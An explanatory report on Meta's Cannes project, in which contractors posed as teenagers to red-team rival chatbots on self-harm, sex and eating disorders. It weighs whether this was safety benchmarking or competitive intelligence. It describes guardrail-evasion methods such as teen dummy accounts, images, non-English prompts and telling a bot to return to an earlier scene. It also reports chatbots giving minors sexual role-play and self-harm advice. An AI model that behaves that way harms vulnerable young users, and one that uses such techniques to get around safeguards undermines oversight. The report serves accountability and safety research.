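# Meta's Covert Testing of Rival Chatbots: Safety Research or Competitive Intelligence?

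## What did Meta's contractors do, and how is it known?

Cannes was Meta's internal name for a project in which hundreds of contract workers posed online as people under 18, sent prompts about suicide, sex, drugs and eating disorders to other companies' chatbots without those companies' knowledge, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. The American technology magazine WIRED disclosed the project in an investigation. *« Benchmarks de sécurité de l'IA »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) dates the investigation to 29 June 2026. Outlets in several languages reported the findings over the following days.

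Meta calls the work safety benchmarking, which means giving one or more systems a fixed set of test prompts and scoring the answers against a safety standard. Critics suspect that safety was a cover for competitive intelligence, which means gathering and analyzing information about rivals to guide a company's own decisions. Both sides are arguing over the same reported facts, which are fewer than the amount of coverage suggests.

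### The companies and the terms

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and has built its chatbot, Meta AI, into all three. Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, put the chatbot's audience at one billion people a month. Cannes targeted three other chatbots. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general-purpose assistants. Character.AI, from the company of the same name, lets people talk with invented characters, many of them created by users.

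Chatbots like these have guardrails, safeguards meant to make them refuse, redirect or soften a harmful answer. If a user asks about ways to hurt themselves, a working guardrail produces a refusal or a helpline number. Red teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses, and with a chatbot that mostly means looking for prompts that get past the guardrails. A dummy account is one opened under an invented identity, here with a birth date that makes the user under 18. A company can apply stricter rules to users it takes for minors, and a tester who signs in as an adult may never encounter those rules.

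Covalen, an outsourcing firm in Dublin, ran Cannes for Meta, so the testers did not work for Meta directly. Covalen belongs to CPL, which is owned by the Japanese group Outsourcing Inc., according to The Journal's *Staff at Irish Meta client firm told 400 jobs at risk*. Meta is Covalen's main client in Ireland, and the staff on long-term Meta projects worked out of a Meta building. They moderate content on Meta's platforms and do AI annotation, which here includes training AI tools to respond to disturbing prompts or to prompts about crime. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports that the firm has about 4,500 employees, some 2,000 in Dublin and the rest in Limerick.

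### How a test ran

A test began with a fake profile. One of the spreadsheets WIRED obtained lists these profiles, each with a name, email address, password and birth date, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. The email addresses were throwaway Gmail and Outlook accounts, and the profiles all had the same password, according to a Chinese report, 新浪网's *Meta被曝让外包人员伪装未成年人，诱导竞争对手AI聊敏感话题* (2026). A common password would let any worker use any profile, though nobody has reported whether the contractors shared them.

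The next step was the prompt, which could be text or an image. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta内部项目曝光：数百合同工装成未成年人，诱导对手AI聊敏感话题* (2026), summarizes the project's instructions as saying that prompts were often designed specifically to draw out answers a chatbot's safety systems should refuse. This is red teaming in the ordinary sense, though the project may also have had other purposes. Many prompts were written as if by a child or teenager in trouble, such as one who was pregnant by an adult, had a classmate with a gun or wanted to hide an eating disorder from their parents.

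The images showed pills, knives, nooses and medical diagrams of gynaecological surgery. Images can expose weaknesses that text does not, since a filter that catches a dangerous phrase may miss the same idea in a photograph. Some prompts were in French or Spanish, according to 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), a Chinese commentary that is hostile to Meta throughout but draws on the same investigation. Prompts in other languages can also expose weaknesses, because a guardrail that works well in English may work less well in them.

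The worker then copied the reply into a spreadsheet for later review. Developers commonly benchmark a model by sending it prompts through a programming interface and collecting the answers with software. Typing into the consumer product from a teenager's account takes far more labour, but it shows the tester what a teenager would see, including any protections reserved for young users. The dummy accounts therefore had a technical use, though that does not settle whether Meta was entitled to open them.

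### Scale, subjects and dates

In a single round, which ended in August 2025, the contractors sent more than 45,000 prompts to the three chatbots. The coverage does not specify whether they sent every prompt to all three, which would mean about 15,000 different prompts, or gave each chatbot its own set, which would mean more than 45,000. It also omits the number of rounds, so nobody outside Meta and Covalen can calculate the total for the project.

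WIRED also reviewed a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds concern suicide and self-harm, and hundreds more concern eating disorders. At least 239, or about 6 per cent, involve sex or romance. Others touch on drugs, profanity and racial slurs. The published breakdown gives a specific figure only for sex and romance, so it doesn't show which subject was most common. The spreadsheet is about a twelfth the size of the August round. It is unclear whether the prompts come from that round or whether their mix of subjects is typical of the project.

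The testing was under way by August 2025 at the latest and was still active on 21 April 2026, a span of at least eight months. Its start and end dates are not public. WIRED reported it in June 2026, and coverage continued into early July.

That span also affects how useful the results could be. The Next Web notes that Character.AI closed its open-ended chat to users under 18 in late 2025, so a dummy account with a teenager's birth date would have had access to a different product in August than in the following spring. Whatever the contractors recorded about Character.AI in the August round described a service that teenagers could no longer use by the time Cannes became public.

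### Meta's defence and the workers' accounts

Meta does not deny the work. A spokesperson told WIRED that testing and benchmarking chatbot responses to help make them safe and age-appropriate is a "responsible, industry-standard practice", and that anyone who suggests otherwise "completely misunderstands" how technology companies improve their systems. The spokesperson also said Meta does not train its models on competitor benchmarking. Covalen did not respond to WIRED's request for comment.

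This defence is rather general, since hardly anyone disputes that companies should test how chatbots answer children. In the remarks the outlets quote, the spokesperson did not explain why the contractors needed invented children for the tests, or why Meta did not tell the rival companies about them.

Former workers described the assignment to WIRED as alarming. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) quotes one who had seen "a lot of things I wish I hadn't." Another, quoted by 爱范儿, recalled that some of the texts had shocked everyone they knew on the project, and that colleagues were sure it would get them into trouble. Their fear was partly legal, because sexual prompts in a minor's voice might lead a chatbot to produce abuse material, which a worker would then preserve by pasting the reply into a spreadsheet. Two lawyers who read examples for WIRED did not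 think they were abuse material. One contractor worried that the project amounted to quietly taking data from rivals for use in Meta's own systems.

These recollections come from a few people out of hundreds and cannot show how common the distress was, but they fit with other accounts of work at Covalen. In July 2025 The Journal investigated the conditions of Covalen staff who trained Llama, Meta's family of language models. Workers described "psychologically distressing" tasks, including pretending to be suicidal or to be a paedophile, so that Llama would learn not to answer such requests. Meta replied at the time that it required outsourcing firms to provide on-site support, including access to mental health resources. A former annotator who had spent 14 months on Meta work through Covalen later spoke anonymously to the Irish Examiner for *AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children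 safe online*. Her job was to write prompts and responses that taught AI systems what they may and may not say about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, sex and child exploitation.

Both stories concern the training of Meta's own systems, not Cannes. That work involved no rival's product and required no false birth dates. The stories do make the account of Cannes more plausible, because Covalen already employed people to write this kind of prompt, on much the same subjects, and Meta was used to ordering it.

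Research on the harm from such work has mostly looked at content moderation, a related job. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from the Australian university, mentions 140 former content moderators at one consultancy who were diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Moderators watch what other people have posted, often for hours and to the end, whereas testers on a project like Cannes play a child in crisis and read a chatbot's replies. Applying the figures for moderators to testers would therefore be a guess.

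### The dispute at Covalen

Covalen's staff were in a labour dispute that same spring. On 27 April 2026, six days after the last date on which WIRED says Cannes was running, managers told workers at a meeting in Dublin that 720 roles were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation, The Journal reported. The union put the number at 704. Covalen had already made about 300 people redundant after a round of notices in November 2025.

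The Communications Workers' Union, which represents several hundred of the staff, was fighting over redundancy pay and union recognition. Irish law entitles workers to redundancy pay only after two years with an employer, and Covalen offered no more than the law requires. About 400 of those at risk would therefore get nothing, according to The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform*. A Meta policy also barred people who left one of its contractors from working on Meta projects at another for six months. Union members voted to strike in May and protested at Meta's Dublin headquarters later that month. RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* reports Meta's explanation that more advanced AI systems would reduce its reliance on outside vendors. Covalen maintained throughout that it was consulting its staff and following the required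 process.

RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts* adds that most of the planned redundancies were understood to fall within one AI project, which it does not name. None of the coverage supports the idea that this project was Cannes or that angry workers leaked the documents. The dispute helps explain the position of the testers, many of whom had been at the firm for less than two years, but it is not evidence of why anyone talked to WIRED.

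### How far the evidence goes

Nearly everything known about Cannes comes from WIRED's investigation, which is based on internal documents and five people with knowledge of the project. The many other reports repeat its findings, though some leave out details such as the nooses. Their agreement on the figure of 45,000 therefore doesn't independently confirm it.

WIRED's report is a fairly good source, though some parts are better supported than others. The project's existence is well established, because Meta defended it when asked. The counts come from documents, which are more reliable than memory, but the public has only WIRED's reading of them. WIRED showed some of the material to a few outsiders, including the two lawyers and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence. Chowdhury reviewed a sample of prompts and a summary of the work. The accounts of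 fear and distress depend on the contractors alone.

The largest gap in the coverage is the lack of overall results. It reports tens of thousands of prompts but no scores, refusal rates or rankings for the three chatbots. ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors, discuss drugs and sex* (2026) describes a single outcome, in which a worker posing as a high-school student asked about getting cocaine and the chatbot refused. Google says its own checks found that Gemini's answers followed its policies. The disclosure of Cannes therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI failed young users. It is also unknown whether the contractors gave Meta AI the same prompts, an obvious step in a comparison.

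The full instructions are missing too, so it is hard to tell who wrote the prompts. One contractor described texts that workers were ordered to test, but other details suggest that workers wrote some of their own. It is also unclear whether each test was a single question and answer or a long conversation. This matters for a safety test because a chatbot that refuses a blunt first question may answer it after an hour of conversation. A scoring guide, if Covalen had one, would show what the reviewers were looking for in the replies.

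In an internal document, Covalen described the spreadsheets as datasets for "model comparison and compliance", which gives their purpose but not who at Meta received them. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* points out that the documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the data. They therefore neither confirm nor contradict Meta's assurance that none of it went into training.

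## Why was Meta under pressure over teenagers and its own chatbots?

The documents do not show what Meta did with the answers, so its circumstances at the time are some of the best available evidence of its purpose. By the end of August 2025, the month the round of 45,000 prompts finished, newspaper reporters, a children's media charity and Meta's own testers had found serious faults in how Meta's chatbots handled sex, self-harm or both. Federal regulators, senators and a New Mexico court took up the subject over the following year.

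Most of the criticism concerned Meta AI, a general assistant open to anyone aged 13 or over, and Meta's AI characters, which are chatbots with names and personalities. Meta made some of the characters and users made others, and a few speak in the voices of celebrities. Meta has restricted teenagers' use of the characters much more than their use of the assistant.

### The Wall Street Journal's tests

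In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on several months of conversations with Meta's chatbots, including some in which its testers posed as minors. Both Meta AI and a wide range of user-made characters engaged in sexually explicit role-play with these testers, according to the technology site TechSpot. One bot using the licensed voice of the actor John Cena did so with a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl. Meta AI sometimes refused or changed the subject, but a tester could override this by telling it to go back to the earlier scene.

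People familiar with Meta's decisions told the Journal that this resulted partly from policy. Under pressure from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta had loosened its content rules to allow explicit material within romantic role-play. Its safety staff had warned in internal documents that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even when a user said they were 13. Zuckerberg had at first resisted keeping younger teenagers away from companion bots, though Meta later barred registered teen accounts from the user-made ones.

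Zuckerberg reportedly told employees, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this." The remark is second-hand and was not about testing, but it shows that Meta's chief executive saw companion chatbots as a race against other companies several months before the first known round of Cannes. The Journal also reported that Meta was the only big technology company to offer such a broad range of social interaction, including romantic role-play. Meta could check that claim only by looking at other companies' products.

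Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, but it blocked sexual role-play with Meta AI on accounts registered to minors and sharply restricted explicit audio in celebrity voices. When the Journal tested again, Meta AI still often went along with romantic scenarios even after users said they were underage.

### Meta's own failure rates

An internal Meta report dated 6 June 2025 gave red-teaming results for an unreleased chatbot product. The figures became public in February 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, in which Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University's engineering school, was an expert witness for the state. According to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), the product failed 66.8 per cent of the tests on child sexual exploitation, 63.6 per cent in a category that combined sex-related crimes, violent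 crimes and hate, and 54.8 per cent on suicide and self-harm.

A failure here means an answer that broke Meta's own content policies, and the rate for each category is the percentage of its tests that produced a failure. For child sexual exploitation, the rate was 66.8%. Because red teamers write their prompts to cause failures, the rates show how well the guardrails held up under attack, not how often teenagers' ordinary conversations went wrong.

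Estimating that share also requires knowing how often teenagers send messages like the test prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 1,000 resembled them and that two-thirds of those failed. About one conversation in 1,500 would then contain a forbidden answer. Any single user would rarely see one, but a service with a billion users a month could still produce a great many. Meta may be able to work out the real frequency from its records, but outsiders can't.

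Some accounts of the figures don't mention that the prompts were adversarial or that the product was unreleased. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, a notice from McCoy's own school, omits both and reports that chatbots violated content policies "up to 67% of the time". A reader would naturally take that to mean two in three of the chats on Meta's apps.

The second omission matters because a company is supposed to find failures before release. If Meta held the product back because of these results, the testing worked as intended. The rates are also weak evidence about the chatbots that teenagers were using in June 2025, which may have done better or worse.

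They do show that Meta had a reason to want figures for other chatbots. A red-team failure rate depends heavily on how difficult the prompts are, so the same chatbot might fail a tenth of an easy set and most of a hard one. Meta could not tell from its 66.8 per cent failure rate alone whether its chatbot was unusually weak or the prompts were unusually hard. Sending the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI would have helped it find out. Cannes could have provided this comparison, but there is no public evidence that it reused the June prompts.

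### The leaked standards

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on a leaked internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The standards allowed AI personas to have romantic conversations with children (Bellan, 2025, *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats*). They also permitted some false information and some answers that demeaned minorities. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them.

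A red-team failure rate counts answers that break the rules, but the leak showed that the rules themselves permitted some of the behaviour that alarmed parents. A chatbot could have flirted with a 14-year-old and still complied. If the June testers scored answers against the standards then in force, they may have passed some romantic exchanges with minors. The public record does not show exactly which policy they used.

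The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbots Allowed Harmful Interactions with Children and Spread Misinformation*, an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, adds that Meta's legal and ethics teams had approved the policies. The entry's AI-generated summary should be read with care. It attributes "direct harm" to the policies and cites a death, but the person who died was a man, not a child, and Reuters reported his case separately.

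Reuters' reporting has held up well. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* honours the two reporters for work on Meta's willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and "AI manipulation". Horwitz had also written the Journal's April story before moving to Reuters. The two exposés are therefore less independent than their appearance in different publications suggests, although the Journal relied on tests and Reuters on a document that Meta acknowledged.

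### Common Sense Media's assessment

Two weeks after the leak, on 28 August, Common Sense Media (2025) released a risk assessment of Meta AI and recommended that nobody under 18 use it. The American nonprofit, which rates media and technology for families, had worked with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. The testers opened accounts with teenagers' ages (14 in the published examples) and raised subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders, drugs and sex. Cannes used much the same method and covered largely the same subjects.

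Common Sense Media's full assessment found that Meta AI helped plan a joint suicide in some conversations. It also describes a test account whose supposed owner said she had dropped to 81 pounds, after which a Meta companion gave her more weight-loss advice. The system's memory feature made this worse by storing the tester's weight goals and bringing them up again, while ignoring harmless details such as her liking for history class. The assessment found clear improvement only in sexual content, where Meta's filters for teen accounts were much better than before the company's earlier fixes, though they sometimes still let explicit role-play through.

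The best-known figure comes from *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025), which Common Sense Media's head of AI programmes gave to the Senate in September. When prompts clearly contained self-harm or suicide content, only about one conversation in five triggered an appropriate crisis response. This figure is not directly comparable with Meta's internal failure rate of 54.8 per cent for suicide and self-harm. Common Sense Media counted conversations in which the chatbot should have offered help and did not, whereas Meta counted answers that broke its policies, and an answer could follow those policies without mentioning a helpline. The products differed too, since Common Sense Media tested the ones that teenagers could use.

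Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, launched a petition against Meta's companions alongside the assessment. It chose to publish its most striking transcripts as examples, so they cannot show how common such replies were. But Torney testified that *The Washington Post* had reviewed the testing and independently corroborated many of the results. Common Sense Media's researchers were still getting harmful answers on 12 September, after Meta had repeatedly said it had fixed the problems.

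Torney told the senators that the dangers existed across the industry but that Meta stood out. He said other leading AI companies had at least made good-faith efforts to build guardrails. The Journal had made the same comparison less harshly. A company accused of being worse than its competitors has an obvious interest in checking whether the accusation is true and in being able to rebut it.

### Washington's response

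The Senate hearing was part of a wider official reaction. Senators had begun investigating Meta in August, after the leak. On 25 August a bipartisan coalition of state attorneys general wrote to the leaders of AI companies about child safety. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions.

The FTC can demand information from companies for a study without first accusing them of breaking the law. It used this power to send orders to Meta and its subsidiary Instagram, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI, Character.AI's maker, Snap and Elon Musk's xAI. Among other things, it asked how each company tested its chatbots for harm to children and how it limited that harm. Cannes tested the products of three of the other companies that received orders. The FTC could compare the companies' answers,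 which gave Meta another reason to find out where it stood.

The FTC inquiry cannot explain the August round of testing, which ended before the inquiry opened. It could help explain why the testing continued into the following spring. But the FTC did not ask companies to test each other's products, and Meta has not publicly described Cannes as a response to the inquiry.

### What Meta changed

At the end of August 2025 Meta announced that it was limiting teenagers' access to some AI characters and retraining its models to stop its chatbots discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance with teenagers. Those subjects also make up much of the Cannes spreadsheet that WIRED reviewed. Digital Watch's *Meta under fire over AI deepfake celebrity chatbots* connects Meta's changes with another Reuters investigation, which had found flirtatious bots imitating celebrities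 and a chatbot of a 16-year-old actor that produced inappropriate images.

In October Meta promised parental controls for early 2026. Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with all AI characters or block particular ones (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*). They would also get a general account of what their children discussed with the characters, but not the full conversations. They would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant, which Meta said would keep age-appropriate protections by default. The company also promised to hold AI chats with teenagers to roughly the standard of a PG-13 film.

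Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, thought Meta's October announcements were about "forestalling legislation" and reassuring parents. He may well have been right about the motive, but a safeguard adopted to head off a law can still protect children.

Meta went further in January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial began, announcing that teenagers would lose access to AI characters across its apps until a new version was ready. The assistant would stay available. Character.AI, one of the companies Meta was secretly testing, had taken a similar step a couple of months earlier by closing its open-ended chat to under-18s. Character.AI made that change publicly, so Meta did not need Cannes to learn about it.

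### The New Mexico case

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, had sued Meta in December 2023, long before most of these disclosures. The case grew out of an undercover investigation in which the state opened decoy accounts in the names of children aged 14 and under. Meta's platforms showed those accounts sexually explicit images and posts even when they had expressed no interest in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. The suit was mainly about Facebook and Instagram as social networks, and chatbots were a late and fairly small addition.

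A jury heard the first phase between 2 February and 24 March 2026. It found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, for a total of $375 million. In May, a judge alone heard the second phase, to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, which roughly means an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or rights of the community. Between the two phases, Meta warned that it might have "no choice" but to cut off access to its platforms in the state, which Torrez called a "PR stunt" (Fortune, 2026).

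Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled for the state on 6 August and ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm to children from its platforms. His judgment, the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), compares the platforms to a factory and the harm to its pollution. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) lists $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and assessment, and the rest for prevention, referrals and oversight.

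With the jury's penalty, the total came to $942 million. Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) compares this with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, a rate at which the company earns $942 million in less than six days. The precedent was probably a bigger threat than the money. In August, Meta was also preparing for a federal trial in California against the first four of 29 states with similar complaints about its social networks.

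The judgment deals briefly with chatbots. Biedscheid cited testimony by Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could use Meta's chatbots for sexualised interactions. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots. Adults in the state may not use them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

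Judge Biedscheid was impatient with Meta's argument that people did not use its chatbots as intended. The company had spent much of the trial explaining how often teenagers got around its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" at this misuse. The judge found that adolescents could reasonably be expected to use chatbots maliciously or mischievously. Hostile prompts are not typical of teenagers' chats, but Meta knows some teenagers will write them, so it can't dismiss its internal failure rates on such prompts as irrelevant.

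The $567 million order against Meta mostly concerns notifications, recommendations, age checks and contact between adults and children. *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026) overstates its effect on Meta's AI products by presenting it as largely a verdict on the company's AI safeguards. The restrictions apply only in New Mexico, and Meta has no deadline for introducing them, as *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) points out. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said it would appeal.

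Scrutiny has since moved to AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as talking to them. Mills reports that on 30 September 2026 Golin asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate whether Meta and OpenAI were deliberately trying to get children "hooked on AI agents at a young age". Mills does not name Meta's agent, which is called Muse. The complaint was about approachable, "cuddly" designs and was not based on tests like Common Sense Media's. The harsher reports about Muse concern adults. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026) covers an investigation into explicit role-play and images resembling real women, and should not be counted as evidence about minors.

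### How the record compares with the dates of Cannes

The known dates of Cannes run from August 2025 to 21 April 2026. The Journal's tests and Meta's internal report came before the end of the August round, so either could have influenced it. The leak of the standards on 14 August may have come before or after the round began, since hundreds of contractors could get through 45,000 prompts in a week or two. The FTC inquiry, the Senate hearing, the new parental controls and the New Mexico jury trial all fell within the following eight months. The judgment came too late to have driven any of the testing that WIRED documented.

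A safety motive fits this sequence of events well. Meta had learned that its guardrails were failing on sexual exploitation and self-harm, and it was retraining its models on several of the subjects that the contractors raised with other chatbots. Meta's staff could have studied how ChatGPT answered a 14-year-old who wanted to hide an eating disorder to help them decide what a good answer looks like. They could also have learned whether a failure was specific to Meta or common to the technology.

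The same events gave Meta both a competitive and a legal reason to test rival chatbots. Zuckerberg did not want to fall behind in companion chatbots, and critics were telling Congress that Meta's were worse than other companies'. Other companies' conduct could also affect how much Meta had to pay in court. Biedscheid reduced the New Mexico fund partly because other social media companies shared responsibility for the harm. That reduction had nothing to do with chatbots and came after the last known date of Cannes, but Meta was facing thousands of lawsuits and could have thought of the argument before the judge's ruling.

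These motives can also be hard to separate inside a company. Biedscheid found that Meta had significantly improved its protections for adolescents during the litigation. The improvements were the same whether the company made them for the children or because of the court case. A manager who commissioned Cannes might likewise have wanted safer answers because unsafe ones were bringing lawsuits.

The overlap in dates is therefore weak evidence for either description of the project. Meta would have had reason to test chatbots on suicide and sex during a scandal about those subjects whether it wanted to make its own chatbots safer, as it says, or to gather material on its competitors. Hardly a month passed between April 2025 and August 2026 without a new disclosure, hearing or court date, so almost any project that Meta ran on teenagers and AI in that period would have coincided with one. The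 start date of Cannes would help a little if it became public. A start before April 2025 would rule out the scandal as the original cause, but it would not show which motive Meta had.

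## What separates safety benchmarking from competitive intelligence?

The timing of Cannes is consistent with both safety benchmarking and competitive intelligence, which have much in common. Choosing between the two descriptions depends on what the terms mean and what evidence each kind of work leaves behind.

### Safety benchmarking

A safety benchmark uses fixed prompts and a scoring rule to produce a rate, such as the share of self-harm prompts that led to a dangerous answer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines red teaming as a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with system developers". A red teamer can keep rewording a prompt until the system fails, which proves the failure is possible but doesn't measure how common it is.

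Testers can easily combine red teaming with benchmarking by writing hostile prompts and sending the same fixed list to several chatbots. Cannes appears to have done this, since its prompts were meant to elicit forbidden answers and the contractors logged thousands of replies. NIST's definition says red teaming is "often" done with the developer's cooperation, so testing without it can still be red teaming.

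NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It tells evaluators to first decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they are measuring, and then judge every system's answers by the same criteria. Meta can't be faulted for not following this guidance, because it was published in July 2026, after Cannes became public, and covers automated tests of capability but not red teaming. Still, the advice on purpose and scoring would suit almost any comparison of chatbots.

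A test that a company runs for its own benefit can still be a genuine evaluation. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing assessments, starts from the objectives of the organisation that wants the test.

### Competitive intelligence and espionage

SCIP, the professional association for competitive intelligence, defines the field as the legal and ethical collection and analysis of information about the "capabilities, vulnerabilities, and intentions of business competitors", according to the encyclopaedia entry *Competitive Intelligence*. A chatbot's dangerous answer about suicide is a safety defect, and to another chatbot company it is also a competitor's vulnerability.

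The entry divides competitive intelligence into setting objectives, collecting data, analysing it and passing the findings to decision-makers. The analysis includes measuring one's own company against its rivals, which the entry calls benchmarking. Evaluators follow much the same sequence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a January 2026 draft that covers defining objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The middle stage of both processes looks like people collecting data about products, and nearly everything public about Cannes comes from that stage.

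Industrial espionage is the unauthorised taking of trade secrets or other confidential information, for example by bribing a rival's employees or tapping its phones. Competitive intelligence relies on open sources. Analysts in technology industries follow patent filings, product announcements and staff moves between firms, according to IEEE's *Competitive Intelligence*. Cannes falls somewhere between the two. Anyone who opens an account can read ChatGPT's replies, so reading them is not much like stealing a trade secret, but the contractors lied about who they were.

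According to LexisNexis, SCIP's code of ethics calls for obeying all applicable laws and disclosing relevant information, "including one's identity and organization, prior to all interviews". The corporate lawyer Jim Nortz, in ACC Docket's *Business Ethics*, reads this as a ban on posing as a customer to get secrets out of a company's employees. Nortz, who regretted once touring a chemical plant disguised as an engineering professor, also vowed never to hire intelligence gatherers who would not follow the same rules. On that principle, Meta would be responsible for the false identities even if it left the work to Covalen.

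The Cannes contractors posed as customers, but they questioned software, and the code's disclosure rule is about interviews. Nothing in the coverage suggests that they tricked an employee into revealing anything. They may not have broken the rule as written, though they might well have violated its purpose. Practitioners disagree about even simpler cases. Aqute's *Is it impossible to stick to SCIP's code of ethics?* criticizes the clause as unclear about whether an investigator has to name the client.

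Another problem is that SCIP defines competitive intelligence as ethical, so a company could rebut the charge of gathering it by proving that its own methods were unethical. It makes more sense to define the activity by its function and judge the methods separately.

### One spreadsheet, two readings

Safety benchmarking can closely resemble competitive intelligence. Suppose, for example, that Meta sent 200 self-harm prompts to Meta AI and to two rivals, A and B. Half the prompts ask about methods, and half ask how to hide injuries from parents. A reviewer marks each reply as a refusal, a redirection to help such as a crisis line, or a failure, meaning the chatbot gave dangerous advice. All figures in the table are invented.

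| Chatbot | Prompts | Refused | Redirected | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 100 on methods | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Meta AI | 100 on hiding injuries | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Rival A | 100 on methods | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Rival A | 100 on hiding injuries | 10 | 75 | 15 |
| Rival B | 100 on methods | 40 | 24 | 36 |
| Rival B | 100 on hiding injuries | 70 | 26 | 4 |

A safety engineer would start with the overall failure rates, which are 30 per cent for Meta AI (60 of 200), 10 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B. Fifty of Meta AI's 60 failures come from questions about hiding injuries, so repairs should begin there. B fails on only four of those questions, so the problem can evidently be solved, and A's 75 redirections are examples of a helpful answer. If retraining cut Meta AI's 50 failures to 10, a second run of the same prompts would show its overall failure rate fall from 30 to 10 per cent.

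A strategist could read the same rows by competitor. B is weak on methods, where it fails 36 times in 100, and very cautious about hidden injuries, where it refuses 70 times in 100. A usually redirects and seldom refuses outright. The strategist can therefore see where each rival's guardrails work and where they fail, without any extra data. Ticong makes the same point about the real project, saying the replies could show when other systems refuse, when they redirect users to help and when their safeguards appear to fail.

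Both readers would have to allow for chance. Meta AI's 10 failures on methods and A's 5 are too close to establish a real difference with 100 prompts each, but the gap of 50 to 4 on hidden injuries is far too big to be luck.

If the two rows for Meta AI were deleted, the spreadsheet would still contain all its data on the rivals, but the engineer could no longer compare their failure rates with Meta AI's. It would therefore be a worse fit for safety benchmarking, though it could still have some safety value because A's good answers would be useful as examples.

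### Six tests applied to Cannes

Safety benchmarking and competitive intelligence can produce data that looks identical, so an outsider has to judge by how a company plans, handles and shares the data. Six criteria would help, and Cannes does not clearly meet any of them.

| Test | Cannes | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| A stated safety question | Unknown | Covalen called the work safety benchmarking, but no question written before the testing has come out |
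| A fixed prompt set and scoring rule | Unknown | Spreadsheets of prompts and replies exist, but no scoring guide has come out |
| The same prompts put to Meta AI | Unknown | No report settles it |
| Warning the maker of serious failures | Not met | Meta never told the makers about the testing, though it may have found nothing serious |
| Publication | Not met | The project became public through WIRED |
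| Limits on who sees the data | Unknown | Nobody has reported who at Meta received it |

The most useful missing fact is whether Meta AI received the same prompts. The Next Web, Ticong, The Decoder and ThePrint don't report whether it did. Covalen's document mentions "model comparison", but the passages quoted by the outlets don't identify the models. Meta's internal red-teaming in June 2025 doesn't establish whether Meta AI received these prompts either.

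If Meta left its own chatbot out of Cannes, its description of the project as safety benchmarking would look much weaker, as deleting the rows in the example illustrates. If Meta included it, the project would look more like a proper benchmark, but that would not rule out intelligence gathering, because competitive analysts also compare their own company with its rivals.

A stated safety question is good evidence of purpose only if someone wrote it down before the testing began. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the aims and approach before collecting any data, and it advises evaluators to label their logs with the purpose of each run. Records like these would be much harder to invent after a scandal than a press statement. Covalen's "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" is only a supplier's label for its own work. Even a sincere question, such as how often rival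 chatbots give a 14-year-old dangerous advice, could interest both a safety engineer and a strategist.

A fixed prompt set and scoring rule would show that Meta was measuring something, but not whether the purpose was safety or competition, because strategists want reliable numbers too. Their absence would be more revealing, since 45,000 unscored replies would be a poor benchmark but still a large collection of competitors' answers. A scoring guide that gave marks for offering a crisis line would point towards safety, while one that gave marks for engaging replies would suggest an interest in the product.

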